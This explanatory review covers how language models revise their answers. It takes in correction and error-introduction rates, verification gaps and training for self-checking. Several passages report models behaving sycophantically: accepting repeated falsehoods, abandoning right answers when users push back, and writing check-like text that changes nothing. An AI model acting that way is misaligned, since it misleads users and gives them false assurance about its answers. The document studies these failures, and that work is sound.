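Stav and colleagues report how many answers changed in each direction. The table uses their figures for Mistral Large on satisfiability problems, where the model gained most, and on the multiple-choice part of BBEH, where it lost a little.

| | SAT | BBEH, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first (p) | 34.6% | 27.75% |
| Corrected, as a share of all items | 32.5% | 8.5% |
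| Spoiled, as a share of all items | 2.1% | 9.75% |
| Right after revision | 65.0% | 26.5% |
| Error correction rate (c) | 32.5 ÷ 65.4 = 49.7% | 8.5 ÷ 72.25 = 11.8% |
| Error introduction rate (e) | 2.1 ÷ 34.6 = 6.1% | 9.75 ÷ 27.75 = 35.1% |
| c/e | 8.2 | 0.33 |
| Threshold, p/(1 − p) | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Limit of repeated revision, c/(c + e) | 89% | 25% |

The model started from similar scores on the two tasks, so the difference comes almost entirely from the rates. On SAT the ratio was about 15 times what it needed to be. On BBEH it fell just short, and the shortfall could easily be chance. The percentages fit a set of 400 questions, in which case the model would have spoiled 39 answers and corrected 34.

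Whether either pair of rates helps or harms depends on the model's starting accuracy. A model that started at 95% on SAT and revised with Mistral's SAT rates would drop to about 92%, while one that started at 20% on BBEH and revised with Mistral's much worse BBEH rates would rise to about 22%.

### Revising again and again

The last row of the table shows where accuracy would end up if the model kept revising and both rates stayed the same. At that point, which we can call L, the answers it corrects in each round exactly replace the ones it spoils, so (1 − L)c = Le and L = c/(c + e). Each round multiplies the remaining distance to L by 1 − c − e:

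accuracy after t rounds = L − (1 − c − e)^t × (L − p)

For Mistral on SAT, this gives 65% after one round, 78% after two and 84% after three. Revision helps when accuracy is below L and harms when it is above, so the threshold and the limit are the same condition. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost most of its original right answers on HLE. Its results there put L at about 14%, and its score had already reached 13.5% after one revision, so further rounds at those rates would have added almost nothing.

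Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this formula and tested it on eight models and eight sets of questions. They measured the rates in a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions were close for Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. They also chose sets of the model's starting answers that ranged from all wrong to all correct. Accuracy ended at about the same level each time, so repeated revision lowered the accuracy of the set that started all correct.

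If e is zero, L is 100% for any correction rate above zero. This happens in experiments where researchers check the model's answers against the answer key and stop once the model is right.

But Yang and colleagues' procedure favours constant rates. They asked the question again each time and showed the model only its latest answer. In an ordinary chat, the model also sees its earlier answers and whatever it wrote about them, so the third round is a different task from the first.

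The rates can also change because the easy corrections come first. Suppose a model has 100 wrong answers. Half are slips, each with an 80% chance of being corrected in any round, and half are errors it can't correct. In the first round it corrects 40 of the 100, a rate of 40%. That leaves 10 slips and 50 errors it can't correct, so in the second round it corrects about 8 of 60, or 13%, even though the model hasn't changed. The rate at which right answers turn wrong can fall in the same way, if the fragile ones change early and the rest are secure.

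Reitich found effects of this kind with arithmetic problems at five levels of complexity. A single pair of rates for the whole set predicted overall accuracy to within a percentage point, but was off by an average of 7 points on individual levels. Using separate rates for each level roughly halved that error. Reitich also chained two operations, first showing one model another's worked solution and then having a third model check and fix the result. Predictions made by multiplying a single set of rates through both steps missed the final accuracy by up to 12 points on some kinds of problem. A forecast from one round is therefore little more than a reasonable first guess for similar questions under the same procedure.

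### Seven models near the threshold

Liu and Meng (2026), in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, independently reached the same condition and measured both rates for seven models on GSM8K, MATH and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer). Only models with an error introduction rate below 0.5% avoided losing accuracy. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 and o4-mini stayed level. The rest got worse, including GPT-5, a strong model.

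The 0.5% boundary describes these models on these tests and shouldn't be read as a general rule. A second pass lowers accuracy when the introduction rate exceeds c(1 − p)/p, where p is the model's initial accuracy and c is the share of its errors that it corrects. For a model that corrects a tenth of its errors, this limit is about 0.5% if the model is 95% accurate and 3.3% if it is 75% accurate. A clean dividing line is also easier to find among seven models than among seventy.

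Liu and Meng's experiment with prompts is more informative, because they deliberately changed one of the rates. GPT-4o-mini changed 2% of its right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell by 6.2 points overall. A rate of 2% can't lower accuracy by more than 2 points in one round, so the loss presumably built up over several. When Liu and Meng told the model to verify its answer before revising, the introduction rate fell to zero and the loss became a gain of 0.2 points. Models that were already below the boundary hardly changed.

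This is good evidence that spoiled answers had caused the loss. However, 0.2 points is also about what the model would have gained by leaving every answer alone. A model that never changes an answer has introduction and correction rates of zero, so its second pass only wastes computation. Liu and Meng similarly think that prompts can prevent harm but that real gains require a higher correction rate, which probably has to come from training. They also tried stopping revision according to the model's confidence. This halted the harmful revisions, but asking for the confidence ratings lowered the score by 3.8 points.

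### What moves the rates

A low introduction rate can come from good judgement or from inertia, and it is hard to tell which from the rate alone. Reitich had Llama 3.2 write four answers to each of 200 school maths problems and asked another model, Qwen 2.5, to choose one. When the original answer came first in the list, Qwen chose it 79% of the time and replaced about 2% of the correct originals with wrong answers. When Reitich shuffled the same four answers, Qwen still mostly chose whichever came first, so it chose the original only 28% of the time. It replaced about 8% of the correct originals with wrong answers and corrected 35% of the wrong ones, up from 26%. Overall accuracy fell from 79.5% to 77%, a difference of only five problems.

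Extra material can also make things worse. In another of Reitich's experiments, Llama 3.2 revised 357 of its own Python programs, all of which had passed their tests. It broke 28 of them when given nothing extra and 100 when given material that a Mistral model had written to help. Reitich did not have it revise the 603 programs that had failed, so the net effect is unknown. To break even, it would have had to repair about 5% of the failed programs when working without the extra material and about 17% when working with it.

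The result also depends on which model is helping which. On 500 arithmetic problems, showing Mistral's worked solutions to Llama corrected 32 of Llama's answers and made 114 correct ones wrong. Showing Llama's solutions to Mistral corrected 263 answers and made 10 correct ones wrong. This is roughly what one would expect, since Llama was much better at these problems, but it means that the rates of correction and harm are not fixed properties of a model.

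It helps to split each rate into two parts, since a reviser has to decide whether to change an answer and then has to write a better one. Suppose a model rejects 60% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. Suppose also that 30% of its replacements for wrong answers are right, and that 30% of its replacements for right answers are wrong. Then

c = 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%

e = 0.05 × 0.3 = 1.5%

This model is twelve times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. That ratio is more than enough for a second pass to help when 75% of its first answers are right, but too low when 95% are. The more accurate the first answers, the better the model's judgement has to be.

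### The generation–verification gap

*Mind the Gap* (2024) turns the idea that models judge answers better than they produce them into something measurable. Let J(f) be the average quality of the answers from a model f, which for right-or-wrong questions is just its accuracy. Now have a model g score those answers, and keep or favour the ones with high scores. Then

gap(f, g) = J(f after filtering by g) − J(f)

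When a model filters its own answers, g and f are the same. Suppose 40 of its 100 answers are right, and it keeps 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. That leaves 32 right and 24 wrong, so accuracy rises from 40% to 57%, a gap of 17 points. The odds formula gives the same result, because keeping right answers twice as often as wrong ones turns odds of 40 to 60 into odds of 80 to 60. A second version of the definition divides the gap by the room for improvement, which is 60 points here, giving a relative gap of 29%.

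The definition is stricter than the everyday idea that a model judges answers better than it writes them. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has no gap on that question, even if it always marks the answer as wrong, because filtering leaves no better answer to choose. The model could still abstain, but this measure doesn't reward abstaining.

In the experiments, the relative gap generally grew with the amount of computation used in pretraining, though it was close to zero on trivia questions. In Sudoku, checking a solution is much easier than finding one, yet only the largest models improved at it. *Mind the Gap* also reports that when models trained repeatedly on their own filtered answers, without new information, the gains ran out after two or three rounds.

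### Why checking can be easier

Producing an answer usually involves a search, but checking one may not. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a chain of reasoning as a route through a network, where the points are statements and the links between them are valid inferences. With five valid inferences available at each of ten steps, there are nearly ten million possible routes, and perhaps only a few reach the conclusion. Checking a route that has already been found requires checking only its ten links.

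Checking a solution and producing one are still closely related. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) notes that anyone with a reliable checker can produce solutions by proposing candidates and testing each one. The difference is therefore the amount of work the search takes. P versus NP is the open question of whether a clever method can always avoid that work when solutions are easy to check.

All this concerns what an ideal checker could do. A language model has to do the checking itself, which is harder for some tasks than others. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) compares several scientific problems. A model can check the complementary strand of a piece of DNA letter by letter. Finding reading frames, the stretches of DNA that could code for a protein, was nearly impossible for the models, but several could still tell valid candidates from invalid ones. The worst case was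 networks of electrical resistors, where the models had to rebuild the calculation to check an answer. When they failed, their checks were wrong too, however much working they wrote out.

A checker can reject good work or accept bad work, and which mistake is worse depends on what happens next. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) analyse systems in which a trained verifier examines each step of a solution as another model proposes it. The model can propose another step if the verifier rejects a good one, but if the verifier accepts a bad step, everything afterwards builds on the error. They prove that such a verifier can make a weak model much more reliable, as long as the model has at least a small chance of producing a correct next step.

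If a solution has ten steps and the model gets each right 20% of the time, it will get all ten right about once in ten million attempts. With a perfect verifier and up to 30 tries at each step, it will succeed about 99% of the time. Rejecting a right answer does more harm in ordinary self-correction, where the model usually replaces the answer once and nobody checks the replacement, so the right answer may be lost. Balcan and colleagues also assume that the verifier learned from an expert or from correct solutions, so their result doesn't show that a model can improve this way without help.

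### Three kinds of gap

Researchers have used the same term for different abilities. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish a factual, a computational and an aesthetic gap.

The factual gap is the difference between recalling a name and recognising it on a list, which psychologists have long studied in people. For a language model, recognition may only require choosing between "true" and "false", while recall requires producing the right sequence of tokens from a large vocabulary. Some of recognition's apparent advantage is an artefact, because a random guess between "true" and "false" is right half the time and a guessed name is almost never right. If 90% of the statements that users submit are true, a model that always answers "true" will score 90%. Davidson and colleagues therefore subtract the score of the best constant answer when they measure how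 useful verification is.

The computational gap comes from search. *Rubric Curriculum RL* says that for many problems producing a solution is "provably harder" than checking one, but this is unproven for the problems covered by P versus NP. The aesthetic gap is familiar to anyone who can recognise good prose but can't write it. Models sometimes rate a stronger model's output above their own but can't match it. The paper argues that search is especially demanding here because creative work has to be both good and new. The judge is also only approximate, so choosing the best of several poems tends to raise quality but can't guarantee a good poem.

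### Invented facts

Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, because it is hard to know how often a real fact appeared in a model's training text. One was that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They worded each fact in ten different ways and trained eight open models on the resulting sentences, two sizes from each of four families. Then they asked three kinds of question that had not appeared in training: what cures the disease, whether Hoibalbali cures it, and whether some other substance does.

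The models learned to recognise the invented facts before they could produce them. This gap usually closed with more training, though not in the smallest Phi-4 model. The training loss, the usual measure of progress, kept falling throughout and did not show when the gap opened or closed. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the invented ones collapsed. The ability to recognise them declined more slowly and levelled off higher, especially in larger models.

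This suggests that a second look could help even without reasoning. A model might fail to recall a fact that it saw only a few times, or long ago in its training, but still recognise it, though only if something puts it forward as a candidate.

The researchers then rewrote every training sentence about a fact to give a new answer and continued training. When asked for the answer, the models gave the new one and almost never the old, but they often accepted both when asked whether a given answer was right. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state and point out that the training text contained no statement that the old answer was wrong. Similarly, reporters who announce a company's new director seldom add that all earlier statements about its director are out of date.

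When a fact has changed, a model is more reliable at producing an answer than at checking one, which is the reverse of the usual case. If it accepts the old and new answers equally often, the check leaves the odds between them unchanged. A user who wants to know whether an answer is current would do better to ask the question again than to ask the model whether the answer is right.

### Real facts in larger models

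To see whether commercial models behave similarly, Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models about S&P 500 closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. People write a great deal about the stock market, less about individual games and very little about old lottery draws. The models could neither produce nor recognise the most obscure facts. They could recognise but not produce many moderately obscure ones, and did well at both for recent, widely reported ones. More reasoning effort made little difference, except that GPT 5.4 became more likely to accept statements, whether they were right or wrong.

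For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time. When checking scores, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. Its "yes" therefore multiplies the odds that a score is right by about 6.7 (0.80 ÷ 0.12), which makes it much stronger evidence than ChatGPT's assurances about *Varghese*.

That figure doesn't apply to self-correction, because the researchers supplied the wrong scores. A model checking its own mistake is judging an answer it already found probable enough to write, so it is likely to accept it more often. This may be why *Mind the Gap*, which had models filter their own answers, found almost no gap on trivia. The models and questions were also different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

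To look for the multi-verse state in these models, Davidson and colleagues asked them whether a song had held a certain position on the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs, in a certain week. The models rejected a wrong song less often if it had held that position a week or so earlier or later than if it was a random song from the top ten. The parallel with the experiment on invented facts is imperfect, because a model that accepts last week's number one for this week may simply have confused two dates. In the experiment with invented facts, there were no dates to confuse, and the models accepted two answers to the same question.

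## Why do models cling to their own answers yet give way when challenged?

A language model may let its own mistake stand until someone points it out, yet drop a correct answer as soon as someone objects. A model that clings to its answers has a low error correction rate, and one that gives way too easily has a high error introduction rate. Experiments that vary the supposed source of an answer and the user's next reply show that the same model can do both.

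### The same mistake in two places

A model may leave a mistake uncorrected because it lacks the knowledge to correct it, or because it has the knowledge but fails to use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tries to separate these possibilities by putting the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. In Tsui's example, the user first asks for 1 + 1 and adds that the answer is 3. In the second version, the user asks only the question, and Tsui writes "The answer is 3" into the model's reply and lets the model continue. The model corrected the user but did not correct the same statement in its own reply.

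The benchmark has 286 trivial questions of this sort, 1,313 school maths problems with a mistake inserted into the solution, and 448 solutions containing mistakes that language models really made. For each model, Tsui calculated

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the mistake in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with it in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when a mistake is in its own reply rather than the user's message. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the mistake is the user's, but only 28% of the time when the mistake is its own, has a blind spot of 65%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models, none of which was a reasoning model. The reasoning models Tsui tested had little or no blind spot.

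Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake shrank the blind spot by 89.3%. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 57% to 90%, about the same as that of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The models evidently could correct many of these mistakes. However, every item in the benchmark contains a mistake, so the result doesn't show how many right answers the same word would make the models abandon.

The two versions differ in timing as well as authorship. A mistake in the user's message comes before the model starts its reply, while a mistake in the model's reply comes when it has just answered and would normally stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the two effects. The test therefore measures whether a model corrects itself without being asked, and a model that fails might still correct the mistake if asked to check.

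Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, so the blind spot isn't an estimate of how many everyday errors models could have caught. Tsui treats this range as a minimum for that share, since a model may also miss a mistake in someone else's text that it knows enough to catch. But any change of wording might have corrected some of these answers, because Tsui had selected cases where the model failed the first time.

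### Where the blind spot might come from

Tsui's explanation is that training data rarely contains corrections. Most example conversations that developers use to train chatbots are polished, and the typical one contains no correction words such as "wait" or "hold on". The typical example has 30 such words in one collection written by reasoning models and 170 in another, though these examples are also far longer, which exaggerates the contrast.

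An experiment by Tsui gives better support. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 short examples of reasoning that included corrections cut its average blind spot from 90% to 22%. The blind spot shrank on maths problems too, although more than 98% of the examples came from outside mathematics. This suggests that the model learned a habit of correcting itself rather than new mathematical knowledge.

Tsui also found that the internal states of two small models differed consistently depending on whether a mistake was in the user's message or the model's own reply. Shifting the state towards the pattern for a user's message made the models correct more of their own mistakes. Adding "Wait" barely moved the state in that direction, so it must help for another reason, perhaps that the word usually comes before a second thought in training text.

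Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a mathematical explanation. They treat a mistake as a small disturbance in the model's internal state and ask whether it grows or fades as the model writes. A number ρ, the spectral radius of the matrix that carries the disturbance forward, measures this growth. They claim that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1. They also claim that a word such as "Wait" triggers correction exactly when κ, the relative size of its effect on the internal state, satisfies

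κ > (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

These claims are inconsistent. Petrova and Vejsiu report a ρ of 1.31 for Llama 3 8B, which makes the right-hand side about −0.13, so any word should work. They call the threshold "vacuous" in this range and say that the model needs more training first, but Tsui found that "Wait" helps in this range. To reproduce Tsui's result they use a ρ of 0.95, but their first claim implies that there is no blind spot to remove at that value. Their proof also derives the opposite inequality, with κ below the threshold, and then reverses it without a sound argument. The training-data explanation has much better support.

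### Showing a model its first answer

Unlike Tsui, who planted the mistakes, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) studied answers that models had chosen themselves. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, they asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. They estimated the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options, rescaled to match its accuracy.

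They then asked each question again in 36 versions. The prompt showed either the model's first answer or "xx" in its place. It also described another model, with a stated accuracy from 50% to 100%, whose answer agreed with the first, disagreed with it or was not shown. This other model was fictional, which let the researchers control its advice.

Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden, but in only 13.1% when it was shown. When Gemma was shown its first answer and given no advice, it never changed its answer, and its confidence ended up about 21 points too high even though it had no new information. Kumaran and colleagues call this choice-supportive bias, psychologists' term for people's tendency to favour an option because they have chosen it.

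When the researchers replaced the model's answer to a very easy question with a wrong one, it changed that answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own, so it wasn't simply copying what it saw. The bias also disappeared when they told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model. Gemma then changed the answer about a third of the time, whether or not the answer was visible. As in Tsui's experiment, the same text had a different effect depending on who appeared to have written it. GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, showed the bias too.

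### How far should advice move an answer?

Since the advice was fictional, following it couldn't make the model more accurate. Kumaran and colleagues instead compared its confidence with what Bayes' rule recommends. Suppose a model is 80% sure of option b, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time says a. The odds on b start at 80 to 20, or 4. The adviser says a 30% of the time when b is right and 70% of the time when a is right, so

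new odds on b = 4 × 0.30 ÷ 0.70 = 1.71

This corresponds to a confidence of 63%. The model should lower its confidence by 17 points but still answer b. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence an average of 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. A drop 2.58 times as large would take this model's confidence to 37%, and it would switch to a. Agreeing advice moved Gemma's confidence only 1.1 times as far as it should have.

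Under Bayes' rule, someone choosing between two options should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than their own confidence. Gemma switched much more readily than this. The table shows the cases where its first answer was hidden.

| Stated accuracy of the opposing model | Bayes' rule: switch if confidence is below | Gemma usually switched if confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
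| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

When the prompt described the adviser as right half the time on two-option questions, which is no better than a coin toss, Gemma still usually deferred to it unless Gemma was at least 77% sure of its own answer. The Bayesian calculation assumes that the two models make mistakes independently, but according to the prompt both had trained on the same data, so a disagreement might reasonably suggest that the question was hard. That could justify some extra doubt, but hardly this much deference.

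A model's bias toward keeping its own answer partly offsets its bias toward giving way when challenged. After opposing advice, Gemma changed its answer 85.0% of the time when its first answer was hidden, and its confidence ended 30 points too low. When the first answer was visible, it changed 39.2% of the time and its confidence ended 9 points too high. Hiding a model's earlier answer would therefore remove the first bias but leave nothing to offset the second.

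Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may have made models too deferential. That can't be the whole explanation, because a deferential model should also give too much weight to advice that agrees with it.

### Preferring one's own work

Choice-supportive bias can also affect models used as evaluators. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang, 2025) found that the bias grew when AI agents perceived that they were in control, and that it may be weaker in larger models. Some of the agents still did better than people on similar evaluation tasks.

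A model could also prefer its own writing to someone else's without this bias, because it tends to write what it rates highly. It will then tend to rate its own writing highly even if it doesn't know who wrote it. Showing models the same work under different names, as Kumaran and colleagues did with the latitude answers, would help to tell these explanations apart.

### Repeating a falsehood fifty times

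In a paper published in *Scientific Reports* in 2026, Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona tested whether models give way when a false claim is repeated. They gave seven models 100 false statements, such as that a square has five sides, and repeated each one up to 50 times in the same conversation. GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of the 100 at first but accepted 18 after 50 repetitions, according to Digital Trends. In 34 of the 100 conversations, Financial Express reports, it rejected a claim, accepted it and then rejected it again.

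The other models did much better. GPT-3.5 affirmed the falsehoods in 12.3% of its replies, GPT-4o in under 1% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 0.08%. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1% to 22.2% when the researchers argued with it, but its replies were often sarcastic and so hard to classify. Models were more likely to accept false claims about obscure subjects, where they presumably had less knowledge to contradict the user.

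The researchers later showed the models their mistaken replies in new conversations. Four of the seven, including GPT-4o, corrected every reply, while GPT-3.5 corrected 32%. So these four models had enough information to reject the claims, but something about the original conversation had kept them from doing so.

All seven models date from early 2025 or before. In the university's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument*, Kelley quotes the senior researcher, Marvin Slepian, as saying that the same faults remained unfixed over the project's three years. But the newer models rarely gave in to simple repetition, which suggests otherwise.

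### Pushback on 2026 models

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven more recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Huang and Zhang replayed a question and the model's answer, added one line of pushback, and asked for the answer again. They then replayed the same conversation without the pushback to measure how often the model would have changed its answer anyway.

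The first set of questions asked whether people in 240 short stories had acted wrongly. The pushback either stated the opposite opinion or disputed the model's answer without offering another. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of pushback added to the share of changed verdicts.

| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User mildly disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
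| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

How easily a model gives in to one kind of pushback barely predicts how it responds to the other. The effect of pushback was nearly 40 points larger on stories where a model was uncertain, meaning its own verdicts varied between attempts, than on those where it always gave the same verdict. Opus 5, however, didn't give way even when it was uncertain.

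Changing a moral verdict isn't necessarily a mistake, so Huang and Zhang also gave six of the models arithmetic problems with definite answers. Sonnet 4.6 mostly corrected itself. When the user stated the opposite answer, pushback made it drop wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points. It wrote out a calculation in 15% of its replies without pushback. Under most kinds of pushback it did so in 70% to 91%, and the great majority of those replies ended with the right answer. Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without any visible calculation, and it dropped right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 percentage points. Counting changed answers alone would not show whether a model was correcting mistakes or making them.

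Written reasoning can also make a model cling to its answer. Huang and Zhang replaced some of Sonnet 4.6's answers with worked solutions. A correct solution made the model less likely to abandon a right answer under pressure, but a solution containing one mistake also made it less likely to give up a wrong answer when the user merely disputed it. The model still corrected the faulty solutions much more often than it abandoned the sound ones.

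Nine of the eleven models ran with reasoning off or nearly off, so they might resist pushback better in normal use. But each faced only one line of pushback, and the experiment doesn't show how they would respond to fifty.

### What makes a model change its answer?

Sonnet 4.6 could redo the arithmetic, but a model often can't work out a forgotten fact. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested mostly small open models on short factual questions and separated what users do, such as asking again or objecting, from any answer they supply. Of 81 errors that Qwen2.5-7B had repeated when asked again, asking more times fixed two and starting a new chat fixed none, but telling the model the right answer fixed 75% to 95%.

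A new chat hides the model's earlier answer, so if choice-supportive bias had been keeping these errors in place, at least some should have disappeared. The model probably just didn't know the answers. Giving it the right answer corrects it, but a user who already knows that answer hardly needs the model, and giving models a plausible wrong answer also led them to drop many correct ones. Saying only "I think that's wrong" unsettled right answers and corrected almost no wrong ones.

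*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that when users pushed back, a Qwen model and a Llama model abandoned 41.8% and 43.1% of their right answers for wrong ones, and corrected only 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong ones. At these rates, the formula c/(c + e) gives break-even accuracies of about 23% and 25%. Pushing back would lower the accuracy of either model if it started above its break-even point.

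A model can also change a wrong answer to a right one for bad reasons. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls this progressive sycophancy, and calls a change from right to wrong regressive sycophancy. Its tests use invented citations to support both right and wrong answers. A model that switches to a true answer because of a fake citation becomes more accurate but no better at judging evidence.

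### Resisting pressure but not evidence

Training models not to give way when challenged can make them cling more to their own answers. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how often four small open models abandoned a right answer when a user suggested a wrong one, and how often they corrected a wrong answer after reading a relevant reference note. They then trained the models to keep right answers under pressure.

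On a fact-checking test, this training reduced Llama 3.1 8B's rate of giving way by 33 points, but it also reduced its rate of correcting errors from the note by 54 points. Ma and colleagues also found that many of the same internal components drive both behaviours, which would explain why changing one often affects the other.

Training can sometimes avoid this trade-off. On questions about lesser-known people and things, the same training cut Llama's rate of giving way by 42 points while its use of the notes improved by 10 points. Training for both goals at once worked on three of the four tests for Llama 3.1 8B, but on only one for Qwen3-8B, which was already the hardest to pressure.

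## Does training teach models to catch their own errors?

Ma and colleagues trained models to respond better when someone disputes an answer. Reasoning models mostly come from a simpler kind of training, in which a program rewards correct final answers and the model finds its own way of reaching them. Researchers hoped this would also teach models to catch their own mistakes. The resulting models are much more accurate than their predecessors and write a lot of text that looks like checking, but researchers have traced little of the improvement to checks made after an answer. Training models directly to check their answers has worked better.

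### Rewarding right answers

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, describe the standard procedure, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several solutions to a problem whose answer the trainers know. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In a common version called GRPO, each solution then receives a score, its advantage:

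advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and is right twice. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the text of the right solutions more probable and that of the wrong ones less probable. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

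A model can learn to check its work without being shown how. If solutions in which it goes back and fixes a step are correct more often, training will favour going back. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that something like this happened during the development of DeepSeek-R1. The model began to stop partway through a solution and reconsider, which the company called an "aha moment".

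However, the model can earn the same reward by getting its first attempt right and never changing it. Aviral Kumar and colleagues tried to prevent this in 2024 with SCoRe, a method that uses reinforcement learning over two attempts at the same problem and gives extra reward for correcting a wrong first attempt.

Ordinary training on final answers has no such bonus and gives every token in a solution the same advantage. If a model finds the right answer, writes "Wait, let me double-check" and repeats what it has just done, training reinforces the double-check along with the reasoning that found the answer. A model could therefore pick up the habit of checking without becoming good at it. Chen, Wang and colleagues cite later analyses in which most of these apparent checks had little effect on the final answer.

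### Checks after the first answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how much such checks contribute. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models, using problems from five mathematics tests. Another model marked each line that stated a possible answer, and people checked 426 of these marks and judged 94% correct. Kang and colleagues counted everything after the first possible answer as reflection.

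More than 90% of the reflections confirmed the previous answer, and in most models fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. Reflection used 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

The 90% figure does not by itself show that reflection fails, because a model should confirm an answer that is right. A more useful measure compares the gain from reflection with the number of errors available to correct. In another experiment, a program stopped one of the models, Qwen3-8B, as soon as it had stated an answer. Accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, and the reasoning became 30% shorter. The stopped model got 19.1% of its answers wrong, so letting it continue corrected a net fifth or so of those errors (3.8 ÷ 19.1). The true share may be somewhat lower, since the program could have stopped the model too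 early in some cases. Even so, reflection made this model more accurate, though it took a lot more reasoning.

Kang and colleagues then tested what models learn from examples that contain a lot of reflection. They took solutions in which the right answer appeared more than six times and made six training sets by cutting the solutions off after its first appearance, its second, and so on up to the sixth. They trained two smaller models on each set, with the same number of tokens in every set. Models trained on the longest solutions scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest, even though they saw only about half as many problems. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later reflection for only 0.3. Kang and colleagues suggest that long solutions show a model several ways of solving the same problem.

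Examples that keep confirming a right answer could hardly teach a model to correct a wrong one, so the researchers made five more training sets, in which the share of solutions that corrected a wrong answer ranged from none to all. After training, the models followed a wrong answer with a right one between 3.6% and 5.9% of the time, with no upward trend as the share of corrections rose. Imitating corrections may be a poor way to learn because the model also learns to write the mistakes that come before them.

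Reinforcement learning also mainly improved first answers. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after this training and found that the accuracy of first answers rose by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while the contribution of reflection rose by only 0.1 and 0.3.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, found even less benefit from checks after an answer. DeepSeek-R1 corrected five wrong answers this way, but all the corrections concerned formatting. QwQ, another open reasoning model, corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

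They then took 62 cases in which one of these models had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut off the text after that answer and prompted the model to work out why it had failed, consider what it could have done differently and change its strategy. The model then got the right answer in 43 cases, so it could evidently solve most of these problems. But the researchers had chosen answers they knew were wrong, much as Huang and colleagues used an answer key to decide when to stop. The experiment doesn't show how many right answers the same prompt would lead the model to change to wrong ones, or how many of the 43 problems it would have solved if simply asked to start again.

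Newer models may check themselves better. Chen, Wu and colleagues found that in MiniMax-M2, self-monitoring made up a larger share of successful solutions than of failed ones, which had not been true of the earlier models. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the limits found in DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ may not be permanent.

### A task with many possible answers

Mathematics problems usually have a single right answer. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, gave eight models the more open task of writing trick questions for a psychological test. In one existing question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people are tempted to say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The models' questions also needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and they couldn't copy questions already in the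 test.

Three of the eight models also judged all the questions. Each model then reflected on its own questions that had failed and tried again, which raised the share of valid questions from 23% to 44%. Most of that gain could have come from simply having a second try. If each failed question had been replaced by a new one with the same 23% chance of being valid, the share would have reached 41%:

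0.23 + 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.41

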